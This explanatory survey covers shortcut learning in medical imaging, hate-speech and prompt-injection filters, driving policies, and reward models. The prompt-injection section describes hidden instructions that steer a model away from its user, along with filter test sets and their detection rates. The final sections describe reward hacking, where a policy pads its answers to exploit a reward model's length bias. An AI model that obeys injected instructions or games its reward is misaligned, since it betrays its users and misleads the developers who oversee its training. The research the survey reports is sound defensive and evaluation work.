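The half of the performance that the networks kept on the Spanish images may not come from signs of disease. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognize a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, about as well on outside images as on familiar ones. Differences in how patients were positioned were also in the same direction in both datasets. If more men than women test positive at both hospitals, for example, a model that partly relies on sex will still benefit from doing so at the second hospital. The researchers conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of COVID-19.

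A model that relies on the spurious cue can therefore outscore one that relies on the real cue, even in an outside test. In the two-cue case, this happens at any second hospital where the spurious cue still matches the diagnosis more than 85% of the time.

Testing a model at more hospitals helps only if the link between the spurious cue and the disease differs between them. A developer can learn more from a second hospital's data by reporting accuracy for each group, such as sick women or healthy men, because a model that relies on the cue fails in every group where the cue points to the wrong diagnosis.

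This check works only if the second hospital recorded the cue. For cues that nobody recorded, DeGrave and colleagues recommend explanation methods such as heatmaps, which led them to the markers. But heatmaps can miss differences between models. In the planted-cue simulation, Pohjonen and colleagues saw no significant difference between the heatmaps of networks with and without spectral decoupling, although the networks' accuracy differed by more than eight points.

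## Test suites for toxicity and prompt-injection filters

A developer who suspects that a filter relies on a particular word, but has no counterexamples, can write some. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) does this for hate-speech filters. It pairs hateful texts such as "I hate immigrants" with harmless ones that differ as little as possible, such as "I love immigrants". A filter that treats the word "immigrants" as a sign of hate will flag both.

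HateCheck contains 3,728 short English texts in 29 tests, 18 with hateful texts and 11 with harmless ones. Templates put the names of seven groups into the same sentences, so a filter that does worse on one group's sentences must be reacting to the name. *Multilingual HateCheck (2022)* extends the design to ten more languages.

In December 2020, Perspective, a comment-scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit, caught 98.6% of the explicit statements of hatred but allowed only 84.1% of neutral statements about the groups and 54.0% of positive ones. SiftNinja, another commercial filter, allowed all the neutral and positive statements but caught only 9.0% of the hateful texts. A filter that never flags anything would get a perfect score on the harmless tests, so scores on those tests mean little without the detection rate.

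HateCheck also revealed a difference between two models that ordinary testing had missed. Röttger and colleagues trained one BERT model on each of two collections of tweets. Each model had an F1 score (which combines precision with the share of hateful texts caught) of about 70% on held-out tweets from its own collection. On HateCheck's neutral statements, one was right 20.6% of the time and the other 58.7%.

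### Identity terms, dialect and biased labels

In 2018, Dixon and colleagues described the shortcut that the CivilComments benchmark tests for, in which filters treat words such as "gay" and "Muslim" as signs of toxicity. In 2019, Sap and colleagues reported a similar bias against African American English, a variety of English common among Black Americans. Part of that bias was in the labels. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet toxic when Sap and colleagues pointed out its dialect.

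Removal methods generally treat labels as correct, so biased labels are a problem for them. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) tested whether methods that had worked on other language tasks would reduce these biases. They used 86,000 tweets and RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019.

Learned-Mixin trains the main model together with a simple model that sees only the cue. Training combines their predictions, so the main model gains little from learning the cue again. The developer discards the simple model after training. The other methods keep only a third of the training tweets. AFLite discards tweets that simple classifiers get right, and DataMaps-Hard keeps those on which the full model has low confidence in the correct label. As a control, Zhou and colleagues also trained on a random third.

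The table gives the false-alarm rate on tweets in African American English, meaning the share of harmless tweets that the model flagged. The last column gives the percentage of Black authors' tweets that the model flagged minus the percentage for white authors, measured on 12,000 other tweets whose authors had stated their race.

| Training | False alarms, African American English | Gap between authors |
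|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.8% | 5.4 |
| Learned-Mixin | 16.1% | 5.1 |
| Random third | 16.7% | 5.0 |
| AFLite | 16.8% | 4.3 |
| DataMaps-Hard | 13.7% | 5.3 |
| Corrected labels | 12.7% | 3.7 |

DataMaps-Hard lowered false alarms by three points but barely changed the gap between the two groups of authors. Learned-Mixin did no better on that gap than randomly discarding two thirds of the data. AFLite narrowed the gap by a point without lowering false alarms. The gap is only an indirect measure of bias because these tweets had no toxicity labels, so Zhou and colleagues had to assume that both groups write toxic tweets equally often.

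Correcting the labels worked best on both measures. Zhou and colleagues had the language model GPT-3 rewrite tweets from African American English into the English more typical of white authors. They removed a tweet's "toxic" label if a classifier found the rewritten version harmless. This affected 954 of 8,260 tweets, and in a sample of 50 they agreed with 84% of the changes. They advise against using the procedure in practice, partly because GPT-3 had probably seen little African American English. The test labels were not corrected, so the test counted it as a success when a model flagged a harmless tweet that annotators had wrongly called toxic.

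Results for individual words were also mixed, with Learned-Mixin reducing one bias but not another. A version aimed at swear words, slurs and identity terms cut the false alarm rate on tweets with swear words from 64.7% to 44.6%. But its rate on tweets with neutral identity terms was 11.2%, compared with 10.2% for ordinary training, and overall accuracy fell from 94.2% to 90.4%. DataMaps-Hard lowered the identity-term rate to 6.3% with no loss of accuracy.

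### Commercial moderation services

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five commercial services using four public datasets. CivilComments contains fairly long comments, and HateXplain contains short posts. SBIC and ToxiGen focus on implicit hate, and ToxiGen's texts are machine-generated. The table shows the services' false-alarm rates.

| Service | CivilComments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
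|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 44.2% | 12.9% | 7.2% |
| Google | 58.4% | 76.8% | 50.3% | 39.1% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 61.2% | 32.0% | 16.4% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 41.1% | 9.0% | 5.6% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 42.3% | 21.8% | 1.2% |

Perspective's false-alarm rate ranged from 1.2% to 42.3% across datasets, so one dataset is not enough to establish a service's false-alarm rate. The low rates also need context, because Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful texts in ToxiGen, and Hartmann and colleagues kept only the CivilComments comments on which all annotators agreed, which probably removed many of the hardest cases.

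To isolate the effect of identity terms, the researchers swapped words for minorities with their majority counterparts and compared the scores. Most minority terms raised the hate score. "Gay" had one of the larger effects, raising it by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. OpenAI's service appeared the least biased. Amazon's was among the most accurate overall but had the strongest bias against Muslim and Jewish terms.

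Tests that swap single words can miss shortcuts that involve related words. Google's service had very high false-alarm rates on some groups, and it flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. Hartmann and colleagues expected the swap test to also show a large bias against Muslim terms, but it did not. They suggest that the service may have reacted to associated words, such as "Islam", that the test left unchanged.

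Hartmann and colleagues reread a sample of the false alarms and judged 13% of Perspective's and 10% of OpenAI's to be hateful after all. The audit, which ran from March to August 2024, is good evidence that commercial filters had identity-term bias six years after Dixon and colleagues described it. It is weaker evidence about the filters on sale in 2026, because the companies may have changed their services since the audit.

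### Trigger words in prompt-injection filters

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in text that a language model will read, such as an email or a web page, so that the model follows them instead of its user's. Many developers screen such text with a small classifier. Attacks often contain words like "ignore", and a classifier can learn to flag the words themselves. One filter flagged the harmless question "Can I ignore this warning appeared in my code?"

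In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) built a test set, NotInject, to measure these false alarms. They ranked words by frequency in attacks and in ordinary requests, and selected those that ranked much higher in attacks. The language model GPT-4o-mini and three human reviewers narrowed the list to 113 trigger words. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless sentences, which people checked. A third of the sentences contained one trigger word, a third contained two and a third contained three.

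Li and Liu also published a remedy. After training a filter called InjecGuard, they gave it every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the filter flagged was a likely shortcut. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences containing the flagged tokens, added these to the training data, and retrained the filter from scratch.

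| Filter | False alarms, NotInject | False alarms, other harmless prompts | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |
| InjecGuard before the remedy | 35.7% | 18.6% | 76.0% |
| InjecGuard after the remedy | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

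The remedy cut false alarms on NotInject by 23 percentage points without lowering detection. A standard method for reducing shortcuts cut them almost as much, to 13.3%, but it also lowered detection to 65.5%. Llama Guard 3 had almost no false alarms, mainly because it rarely flagged anything.

About half of the 23-point drop in the false-alarm rate only reversed an earlier increase. Li and Liu had added 435 artificial attacks in formats such as emails and spreadsheets, which raised the rate from 24.8% to 35.7%. The final filter's rate was 12 points lower than the rate before that addition.

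The test sentences also closely resemble the sentences added to training as a remedy, because GPT-4o-mini wrote both using the same instructions and the same pattern of one, two or three suspect words. Li and Liu did not train on NotInject, but a filter could do well on it by learning what such sentences look like.

Newer filters raise fewer false alarms on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed (2026)* reports none for ShieldGemma or for LLaDA-Guard, the filter it introduces. The false-alarm rate for another filter, Granite, rose from 1.8% with one trigger word to 10.6% with three, so at least one filter still relies on the shortcut.

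### Tests on text from other sources

InjecGuard later became PIGuard (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025). In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested PIGuard and 14 other filters on the kind of text that AI agents read. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a calendar or a bank's payment system, and reading the results. Liu ran the correct tool calls from two simulated test environments, AgentDojo and τ-bench, without any attack, so any alarm a filter raised on the results was false.

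The table combines these results with the NotInject scores that Li and Liu reported. It uses InjecGuard's score for PIGuard because the two filters gave identical scores on every input in Liu's tests.

| Filter | NotInject | Web pages, emails and software documentation | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 3.8% | 30.1% | 66.9% |
| PIGuard | 12.7% | 9.4% | 29.5% | 11.0% |

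PIGuard's 31-point advantage on NotInject almost vanished on AgentDojo, grew on τ-bench and reversed on ordinary text. On AgentDojo, PIGuard's false alarms would have interrupted 59.8% of the tasks, since a single alarm stops a task.

Trigger words do not explain many of these errors. PIGuard classified "Password updated." as an attack with full confidence when the message was in the format that AgentDojo's tools use. On a related set of AgentDojo outputs, removing the field names cut PIGuard's false alarms from 20.0% to 6.7% and left detection nearly unchanged. The filter apparently relied on formatting, and a test suite of ordinary sentences cannot reveal that reliance.

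Detection rates varied even more. Liu set each filter's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the harmless texts in a test set. At that threshold, PIGuard detected 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA, a public collection of emails, tables and code with inserted instructions, but 52.7% in τ-bench and 2.1% in AgentDojo. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 BIPIA examples, but none of the attacks that BIPIA reserves for testing. BIPIA was also one of the two attack sources Li and Liu used to measure detection.

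Some newer filters did much better. Horizon-Labs, which its developers trained on text resembling tool results, had false-alarm rates of 0.0% on AgentDojo and 0.7% on τ-bench, and detected 82.2% and 100% of the attacks. Liu's study is a single-author preprint. Liu used an AI assistant to write the code, run the experiments and draft the text, but the code is public.

The remedy helped less on text from other sources. In Li and Liu's tests, it cut false alarms by almost two thirds on NotInject but by only about a quarter on harmless prompts from two other benchmarks. Neither they nor Liu compared the same filter with and without the remedy on tool results. Shire and Kim (2026) found a similar pattern with a similar remedy in *PIDS-Bench*. They trained two kinds of network five times with extra harmless examples that resemble attacks and five times without them. The extra examples nearly eliminated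 false alarms on 600 harmless prompts the researchers had written for the purpose, but the problem largely remained on 872 harmless prompts about security and related topics from public collections. Without the extra examples, a filter with an F1 score above 98% on ordinary test data flagged about a third of the prompts from public collections.

The remedy therefore worked mainly on text similar to what was used to apply it. Shire and Kim did not test whether additions drawn from the public collections would have worked better. *When Benchmarks Lie (2026)* found a related problem in detection. Ordinary cross-validation, which tests on held-out examples from the same 18 datasets used in training, overstated AUROC by 8.0 to 16.5 points compared with testing on a dataset left out of training. A classifier could also identify a prompt's source dataset from a language model's internal representation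 with 96.6% accuracy, much as classifiers in pathology could identify the hospital.

### From a test suite to live traffic

A failed test is strong evidence of a specific fault, because the text is plainly harmless and the suspect word is the obvious reason the filter flagged it. A passed test is weaker evidence because, as Röttger and colleagues warn, good results on HateCheck show only that a filter lacks a particular weakness. They also suggest training on new examples that resemble the failed tests. This may fix the fault, but it makes the suite a less independent check afterwards.

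Like accuracy, the false-alarm rate in use depends on how common each kind of message is. A suite covers only the kinds of text its designers thought of and doesn't measure how often people send them, so its false-alarm rate can be higher or lower than the rate in use. ProtectAI v2 flagged far more of NotInject than of ordinary text, while PIGuard flagged more than twice as many routine AgentDojo results as sentences written to provoke false alarms.

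A filter that flags none of NotInject's 339 sentences could still wrongly flag up to about 0.9% of similar sentences, at the 95% confidence level. On a service that receives a million such messages a day, that would be almost 9,000 false alarms a day.

When harmful messages are rare, a smaller share of a filter's alarms are correct, as with tests for rare diseases. Half of the CivilComments sample in the 2024 audit was toxic, and about 96% of Perspective's alarms on it were correct. With the same error rates on a site where 1% of comments are toxic, only about 19% of its alarms would be correct.

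## Driving policies and reward models, whose output changes their data

A driving policy is a program that turns sensor readings into steering, throttle and braking, and each action changes its next input. A reward model scores a language model's answers during training. Its scores change the answers it receives later, because the language model learns to write answers that score highly.

Researchers often test a driving policy on recordings, by comparing its output with what the human driver did. Such an open-loop test measures a different average from a closed-loop test, in which the policy itself drives:

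$$\text{open-loop error} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\text{human}}}\big[\ell(\pi,s)\big], \qquad \text{closed-loop error} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi}}\big[\ell(\pi,s)\big]$$

Here $\ell(\pi,s)$ is the error of policy $\pi$ in situation $s$, $d_{\text{human}}$ is the mix of situations that arise when a human drives, and $d_\pi$ is the mix that arises when the policy drives. Even rare errors add up in a closed loop. If one action in a thousand is an unrecoverable mistake and the policy acts ten times a second, it has a 55% chance of driving for one minute without one.

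### Copying the last action

Most of the policies discussed here learn by imitation. They train on recordings of an expert, either a person or a program, to predict the expert's action in each frame. That action rarely changes from one frame to the next. If it stays the same in 95% of frames, a policy that always repeats the previous action is right 95% of the time on recorded data, whatever the cameras show. When this policy drives, the previous action is its own, so a car that is braking at a red light will keep braking indefinitely after the light turns green.

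The frames where the action changes are a rare group in which copying the previous action scores 0%. Missing one of them also leads to situations that the recordings hardly contain. Drivers usually set off soon after the light changes, so a policy that misses the moment to start has little training data on standing in front of a light that has long been green.

A driving policy can infer the previous action even when it is not an explicit input. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera image that shows a dashboard light, which comes on when the driver brakes. A policy can learn to brake only when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking. A network can also infer the last action from the car's speed or from successive images.

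Information about the past can therefore make a policy score better on recordings but drive worse. De Haan and colleagues reprint results from another team, which trained two policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, one with the car's recent path as an input and one without. The policy with the path was better at predicting held-out expert actions, with a perplexity of 0.834 compared with 0.989 (lower is better). When it drove, it covered 54% of the other policy's distance and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4.

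De Haan and colleagues propose experiments to find which inputs matter. They train one network that can run with any subset of its inputs, then search for the subset that works best. To compare subsets, they either run the network with each one or ask an expert what to do in the situations it reaches. On two simple control tasks, a few dozen trial runs were enough to identify the right inputs. They validated the method only in such tasks and in video games, where a bad candidate does no harm, but trying out candidates in a real car would be dangerous.

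*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) describes cars that never start moving in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and calls this the inertia problem. In the training data, a stationary car almost always remained still in the next frame, so policies learned to associate low speed with not accelerating. The share of test drives that failed because the car did not move rose with the amount of training data, and in most conditions policies trained on 10 hours of driving did better than those trained on 100. Most of the extra hours contained more of the same ordinary driving.

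Codevilla and colleagues added a second output that predicts the car's speed from the camera image. The image representation must then contain visual signs of speed, such as free road ahead, which makes the policy less dependent on the speed reading. In a new town with new weather, the share of drives that reached their destination in time without a collision rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets, from 54% to 56% in regular traffic, and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. Some cars still refused to start, and the researchers say the method is not a final solution. They also found that changing only the random seed could change the success rate by up to 42%, so a comparison based on one trained policy per method is weak evidence.

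### Remedies for copying, tested in simulators

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) adapted adversarial removal to this shortcut. The previous action is usually also the correct next one, so removing all information about it would remove most of what the policy needs. The method therefore also gives the adversary the correct next action. The representation can then help the adversary only through information about the previous action that the next action doesn't provide, and training removes only that information. This is the same-label condition from the theory of counterfactual invariance, with the expert's action as the label.

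They tested the method on six simulated robot-control tasks. In one, where a one-legged robot has to hop forward, ordinary training with two successive observations earned a reward of 293, and the full method earned 1,086. Without the correct action as an input to the adversary, the method earned only 322. A version that used the adversary alone earned 683, although its error in predicting recorded actions was more than ten times that of ordinary training. A developer who chose between the adversary-only policy and the ordinary one by their accuracy on recordings would have picked the worse policy.

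The improvement was not significant with camera images as input, and driving policies depend on images. In *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021) therefore retested the method in CARLA's dense traffic and proposed a simpler one. They train a small network to predict each action from earlier actions alone. It fails mostly on frames where the expert reacted to something on the road, and they give these frames more weight when training the driving policy. If actions change in 5% of frames, a policy that copies the previous action is wrong only 5% of the time, so ordinary training favors it over any policy that responds to the road but gets more than 5% of the recorded actions wrong. Counting each change ten times raises the copying policy's weighted error to 34%.

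The method resembles JTT, except that the first model's only input is the shortcut, so a frame does not gain weight just because its image is hard to interpret. Frames with wrongly recorded actions would still gain weight. When the weights were very large, the policy sometimes failed even to stay in its lane.

The table gives the share of test drives that each policy completed. History dropout, an earlier method, randomly hides past images during training.

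| Policy | Speed reading available | Speed reading withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Latest image only, ordinary training | 42.7% | 9.2% |
| Several images, ordinary training | 33.0% | 25.7% |
| Several images, history dropout | 34.0% | 25.3% |
| Several images, adversarial removal | 35.7% | 27.4% |
| Several images, more weight on changes | 43.4% | 36.8% |

Adversarial removal improved on ordinary training by less than three points in both settings, a difference within the variation between runs. So its large advantage on the robot tasks hardly transferred to driving images, even though both tests were simulations.

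The value of the weighting method depends on the baseline. When the policy received a speed reading, the method raised success by 10 points over ordinary training on several images, but a policy that saw only the latest image did about as well. The weighting still reduced collisions and made results more consistent. Without the reading, a policy needs past images to judge its speed, and the method beat the best ordinary policy by 11 points.

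Another approach is to let the policy learn from its own driving. In *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) combined imitation with reinforcement learning, in which a policy tries actions in a simulator and training favors those that earn rewards. They tested it on recorded traffic situations from the Waymo Open Dataset but gave the car new destinations, which often made it wrong to continue the earlier motion. For example, the car might have to turn where the original driver went straight.

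| Outcome of 9,096 test scenarios | Imitation only | Imitation and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination | 30.8% | 49.6% |
| Stuck | 44.7% | 1.3% |
| Collided | 15.6% | 22.3% |
| Left the road | 8.9% | 26.8% |

The combined method nearly eliminated stuck cars, but it doubled the share of drives that ended in a collision or off the road, from 24.5% to 49.1%. Some increase is to be expected, because stuck cars rarely hit anything, but counting only stuck cars would miss it. Zhou and colleagues tried weighting safety five times as heavily in the rewards, which lowered the share of cars that left the road but raised the share that collided.

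### Planning from the car's own motion

The car's own motion is also a strong shortcut in real recordings. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, studied nuScenes, a public collection of real drives that many researchers use to test planners. A planner predicts the car's path over the next few seconds. They usually score the predicted path by its distance from the path the driver took and by how often the car would hit another object. The car drives straight ahead in 73.9% of the data, so its current motion predicts most of the paths.

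To measure how well a planner can score using this shortcut alone, they trained a small network called Ego-MLP that receives the car's speed, acceleration, heading and driving command ("ego status") but no images. They compared it with UniAD and VAD, two well-known planners that use cameras. They also introduced a score for how often the planned path crosses the edge of the road. The table gives averages over the first three seconds of the path.

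| Planner | Distance from driver's path | Collisions | Crosses road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead at current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP, no cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| VAD, cameras and ego status | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| UniAD, cameras and ego status | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD, cameras only | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| UniAD, cameras only | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |

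The network without cameras matched the planners with cameras on the two usual scores. Li and colleagues also replaced all of VAD's camera images with blank ones. VAD could no longer detect anything, yet its planned paths hardly got worse. But setting the speed reading to 100 meters per second made its paths wildly impractical.

The road-edge score gives a different ranking. UniAD crossed the edge about half as often as Ego-MLP, so its cameras did contribute something that the older scores had missed. Similarly, *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) argues that open-loop tests are still meaningful and that what matters is which situations and scores they use. Researchers can use recordings to detect a shortcut by changing the inputs, as Li and colleagues did, but not to find out where the car would end up after following its own plans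 for a minute.

This limits the evidence for remedies that researchers test on nuScenes. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) presents a planner with two branches. One branch plans from the surroundings without ego status before the planner combines the two. The paper reports less reliance on ego status and leading open-loop results. The method aims to reduce that reliance, but a closed-loop test is needed to establish whether the car drives better as a result.

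In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) checked published results for such a link. Their closed-loop measure was the driving score in Bench2Drive, a CARLA benchmark with 220 short routes. The score is the percentage of a route that the car completes, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle. Among seven methods, UniAD had the smallest distance error on recordings but the second-lowest driving score. Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36 between error and driving score, where −1 would be ideal. The values in their table give −0.14, but with either figure, distance error predicted driving score poorly.

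NAVSIM, a newer open-loop benchmark, matched the driving score much better. It scores a planned path by whether it would cause a collision, leave the drivable area or make progress, rather than by its distance from the driver's path. Across eight methods, its overall score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the driving score. Progress alone had a correlation of 0.83, and avoiding collisions only 0.45, partly because all eight methods scored close to the maximum on avoiding collisions. SafeDrive, the most cautious method, fell from third place in NAVSIM to fifth in Bench2Drive, which Wang and colleagues attribute to Bench2Drive's penalties for driving too slowly. Eight methods are too few for a reliable estimate, and the figures come from different papers. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends at least one test on real recordings and one closed-loop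 test with traffic that reacts to the car.

### Closed-loop benchmarks and their own shortcuts

Some researchers have tested their remedies in a closed loop. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) attributes causal confusion to training that depends too much on the expert's recorded path, and instead supervises the policy with information from the car's perception. It reports a driving score of 78.08 and a success rate of 48.64% on Bench2Drive, well above earlier methods. In 2026, Wang and colleagues listed five methods with higher driving scores, from 83 to 89. Better perception or planning can also raise the score, so a high score does not establish that a method solved causal confusion.

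The benchmark can also do part of the driving. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) examined the Bench2Drive controller that converts a policy's planned path into steering. They found that it often steered towards the next point on the route instead of following the planned path, in some scenarios in more than half of all frames. They disabled this behaviour and retested two policies on ten routes.

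| Policy | Driving score, standard controller | Driving score, policy steers |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 53.42 | 19.76 |
| VAD | 52.37 | 52.49 |
| Constant speed, no cameras | 48.57 | – |

UniAD's success rate fell from 30% to zero, while VAD was unaffected. The last row shows a baseline that drives at 5 meters per second and steers towards the next route point without sensing the road. It came within five points of both policies under the standard controller, just as Ego-MLP had matched camera-based planners on nuScenes. Closed-loop testing removes the advantage of copying recorded actions, but it can introduce a new shortcut.

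The route points also differed from those in the training data, since they were about ten times as far ahead and moved in jumps. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues matched them more closely to the training data, UniAD's score recovered to 26.06 and VAD's rose to 59.32. Part of the apparent poor driving therefore came from a mismatch that the benchmark had created.

Bench2Drive's comfort score was even less reliable. It measures the share of one-second segments with smooth motion, and it counts a stationary car as smooth. Across eight policies, the score correlated at 0.97 with the time the car stood still. A policy with the inertia problem would therefore rank among the most comfortable. Scoring comfort per meter driven reduced the correlation to 0.06.

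Closed-loop tests can also reuse training scenarios, so a policy may succeed by memorizing them. To address this, *Fail2Drive* (2026) provides 200 CARLA routes with 17 new kinds of scenario, and pairs routes to measure how the new scenarios affect performance. The success rate of seven recent models fell by 22.8% on average, which *Fail2Drive* attributes largely to shortcuts. Impossible tasks are an unlikely explanation, because a program with complete information about the simulation can check that the new scenarios are solvable. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) traces many failures in CARLA to the program that supplied the training drives and to a lack of variety in the scenarios. Its own policy matched that program on one benchmark but performed much worse when trained without one of the towns.

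Some newer driving policies include a language model. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) notes that these policies have improved closed-loop results, but it is unclear whether they reason about causes or rely on shortcuts in the language. Standard driving scores cannot distinguish causal reasoning from these shortcuts.

All these comparisons used simulators or recorded data. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) calls CARLA the most widely used environment for testing remedies against copying, and *PlanT 2.0* warns that some of the failures it found may be specific to CARLA. At least one policy, ChauffeurNet, has driven a real car. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, who proposed history dropout, demonstrated it in 2018, but they measured the effects of their training changes in simulation. To show transfer to roads, researchers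 would have to drive comparable routes with and without the remedy, which none did in the experiments described here.

### Length bias in reward models

Developers commonly train a reward model on pairs of answers in which people have marked the one they prefer. The reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model, which is the policy here, to produce answers that score higher. If people preferred the longer answer in most pairs, length predicts the label, and the reward model can learn to reward length itself.

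Reward hacking means that a policy earns a high reward without meeting the actual objective. According to *ODIN* (2024), the most common form in practice is that language models trained with a reward model write longer answers that look more detailed or better formatted but are no better.

The usual fixed test measures how often the reward model agrees with people on pairs of answers that were not in its training data. If people also preferred the longer answer in most of those pairs, a bias toward length improves the result, so a developer who uses this test to choose a reward model may keep the bias. The test is also a poor predictor of how much harm the bias will do once a policy is trained to raise the reward model's score.

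Suppose the reward model's score equals an answer's quality plus $bL$, where $L$ is the amount of unnecessary extra length, and that extra length lowers quality by $cL^2$. An answer with initial quality $q_0$ then has the score

$$S(L) = q_0 - cL^2 + bL$$

The score is highest where its derivative, $b - 2cL$, is zero, so training moves the policy to $L = b/(2c)$. At that length, quality has fallen by $b^2/(4c)$, but the developer sees the score rise by the same amount.

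For example, let $L$ be in hundreds of words, with $b = 0.1$ and $c = 0.01$. If two test answers differ by 100 words, the bias can reverse their order only when their quality differs by less than 0.1 points. If most pairs differ by about one point, the bias will barely affect the result of the fixed test. Yet the policy will add 500 words to its answers and lose 0.25 points of quality. This happens because training pushes length in the direction that the reward model overrates, while length in a fixed test varies for reasons unrelated to the reward model.

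If a removal method eliminates 90% of the bias, so that $b = 0.01$, the policy adds only 50 words, and the loss falls by 99%, to 0.0025 points. But for questions where extra length does little harm, $c$ might be 0.001 instead of 0.01. With the same remaining bias, the policy again adds 500 words to those answers, although the loss is only 0.025 points.

### Separating length from quality

A simple correction is to subtract a penalty $pL$ from the score, which changes the policy's choice to $L = (b-p)/(2c)$. This is exact when $p$ equals $b$, but the bias may differ between kinds of question. If $b$ is 0.1 for factual questions and 0.3 for requests for advice, and $c$ is 0.01 for both, a penalty of 0.2 makes the factual answers 500 words too short and the advice 500 words too long. A short factual answer could not lose that many words, so the policy would make it as short as possible.

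*ODIN* instead changes the reward model, giving it two output layers, or heads, that share one representation. One head learns the part of the reward that correlates with length, and the other learns the rest, which should reflect quality. The developer discards the length head before reinforcement learning, so the policy trains only on the quality score. This resembles the methods for medical images that split a representation into one part for the diagnosis and one for the cue.

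*ODIN* tested its method by training policies and comparing the best quality each approach achieved at different answer lengths. Another model rated the quality and may itself rate long answers higher, so a comparison of averages could favor the more verbose policy. Comparing answers of equal length largely avoids this problem. *ODIN* reports better quality at a given length than earlier approaches had reached with a search for settings that used more compute. The advantage held for two reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and ReMax. *ODIN* also tuned the main alternatives, length penalties and a cap on the reward, which makes the baseline stronger.

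These results are more informative than accuracy on fixed pairs, because the policies could exploit any remaining bias. They still depend on the rating model. If the reward model and the rating model both overrate the same feature at a given length, such as a confident tone, a policy that exploits that feature will appear to have improved.

A quality score that is uncorrelated with length in the comparison data can still reward length in some answers. It might rise with length for lists and fall with length for prose, so that the two trends cancel out. Reinforcement learning would then favor long lists. The correlation is an average over the answers in the fixed data, and training changes which answers the reward model scores.

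Removing all reward for length can make answers worse, because some questions need long answers. Suppose extra length adds $aL - cL^2$ to quality, so that the best length is $a/(2c)$. If the reward also includes a bias of $bL$, the policy chooses length $(a+b)/(2c)$ and gains $(a^2-b^2)/(4c)$ in quality over the shortest answer. If a removal method eliminates all credit for length, including $a$, the policy chooses $L = 0$ and gains nothing. In this model, complete removal beats no correction only if the bias $b$ is larger than $a$, the real initial benefit of length.

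### A second cue

Reward models can overrate several features at once, and correcting one may shift a policy toward another, as with the image benchmarks that contain two spurious cues. Suppose the score also includes $b_2F$, where $F$ is the amount of unnecessary formatting, such as headings and bold type. If length and formatting lower quality independently of each other, correcting the length bias doesn't change how much formatting the policy uses.

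If readers have limited patience for both together, the total cost might be $c(L+F)^2$, and the score becomes

$$S(L,F) = q_0 - c(L+F)^2 + b_1L + b_2F$$

A unit of length now lowers quality as much as a unit of formatting, so the policy uses only the feature with the larger bias. With $b_1 = 0.4$, $b_2 = 0.3$ and $c = 0.1$, it adds two units of length and no formatting, and quality falls by 0.4 points. Once the developer eliminates the length bias, the policy adds 1.5 units of formatting and no length, and the loss shrinks to 0.225 points. The correction therefore recovers less than half of the lost quality.

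Before the correction, the policy's answers contained no unnecessary formatting, so a developer reading them would have had no reason to suspect a second bias. The developer may also miss it in the original comparison data if few of the answers there were heavily formatted. The developer can find it by training a new policy against the corrected reward model and reading its answers.

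## Observations of systems in use

Simulators and stored data only approximate the conditions in which people rely on a model. Hospitals have published some results from running models on new patients, which are good evidence that accuracy often falls. There is far less evidence on whether methods that remove spurious correlations help in live use.

### Accuracy on outside data

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) covers 83 studies from January 2015 to April 2021 that compared a model's performance on internal and external data. Of the 86 algorithms in these studies, 70 (81%) did worse on the external data. On a scale from 0 to 1, performance dropped by at least 0.05 for 42 of the 86 (49%) and by at least 0.10 for 21 (24%).

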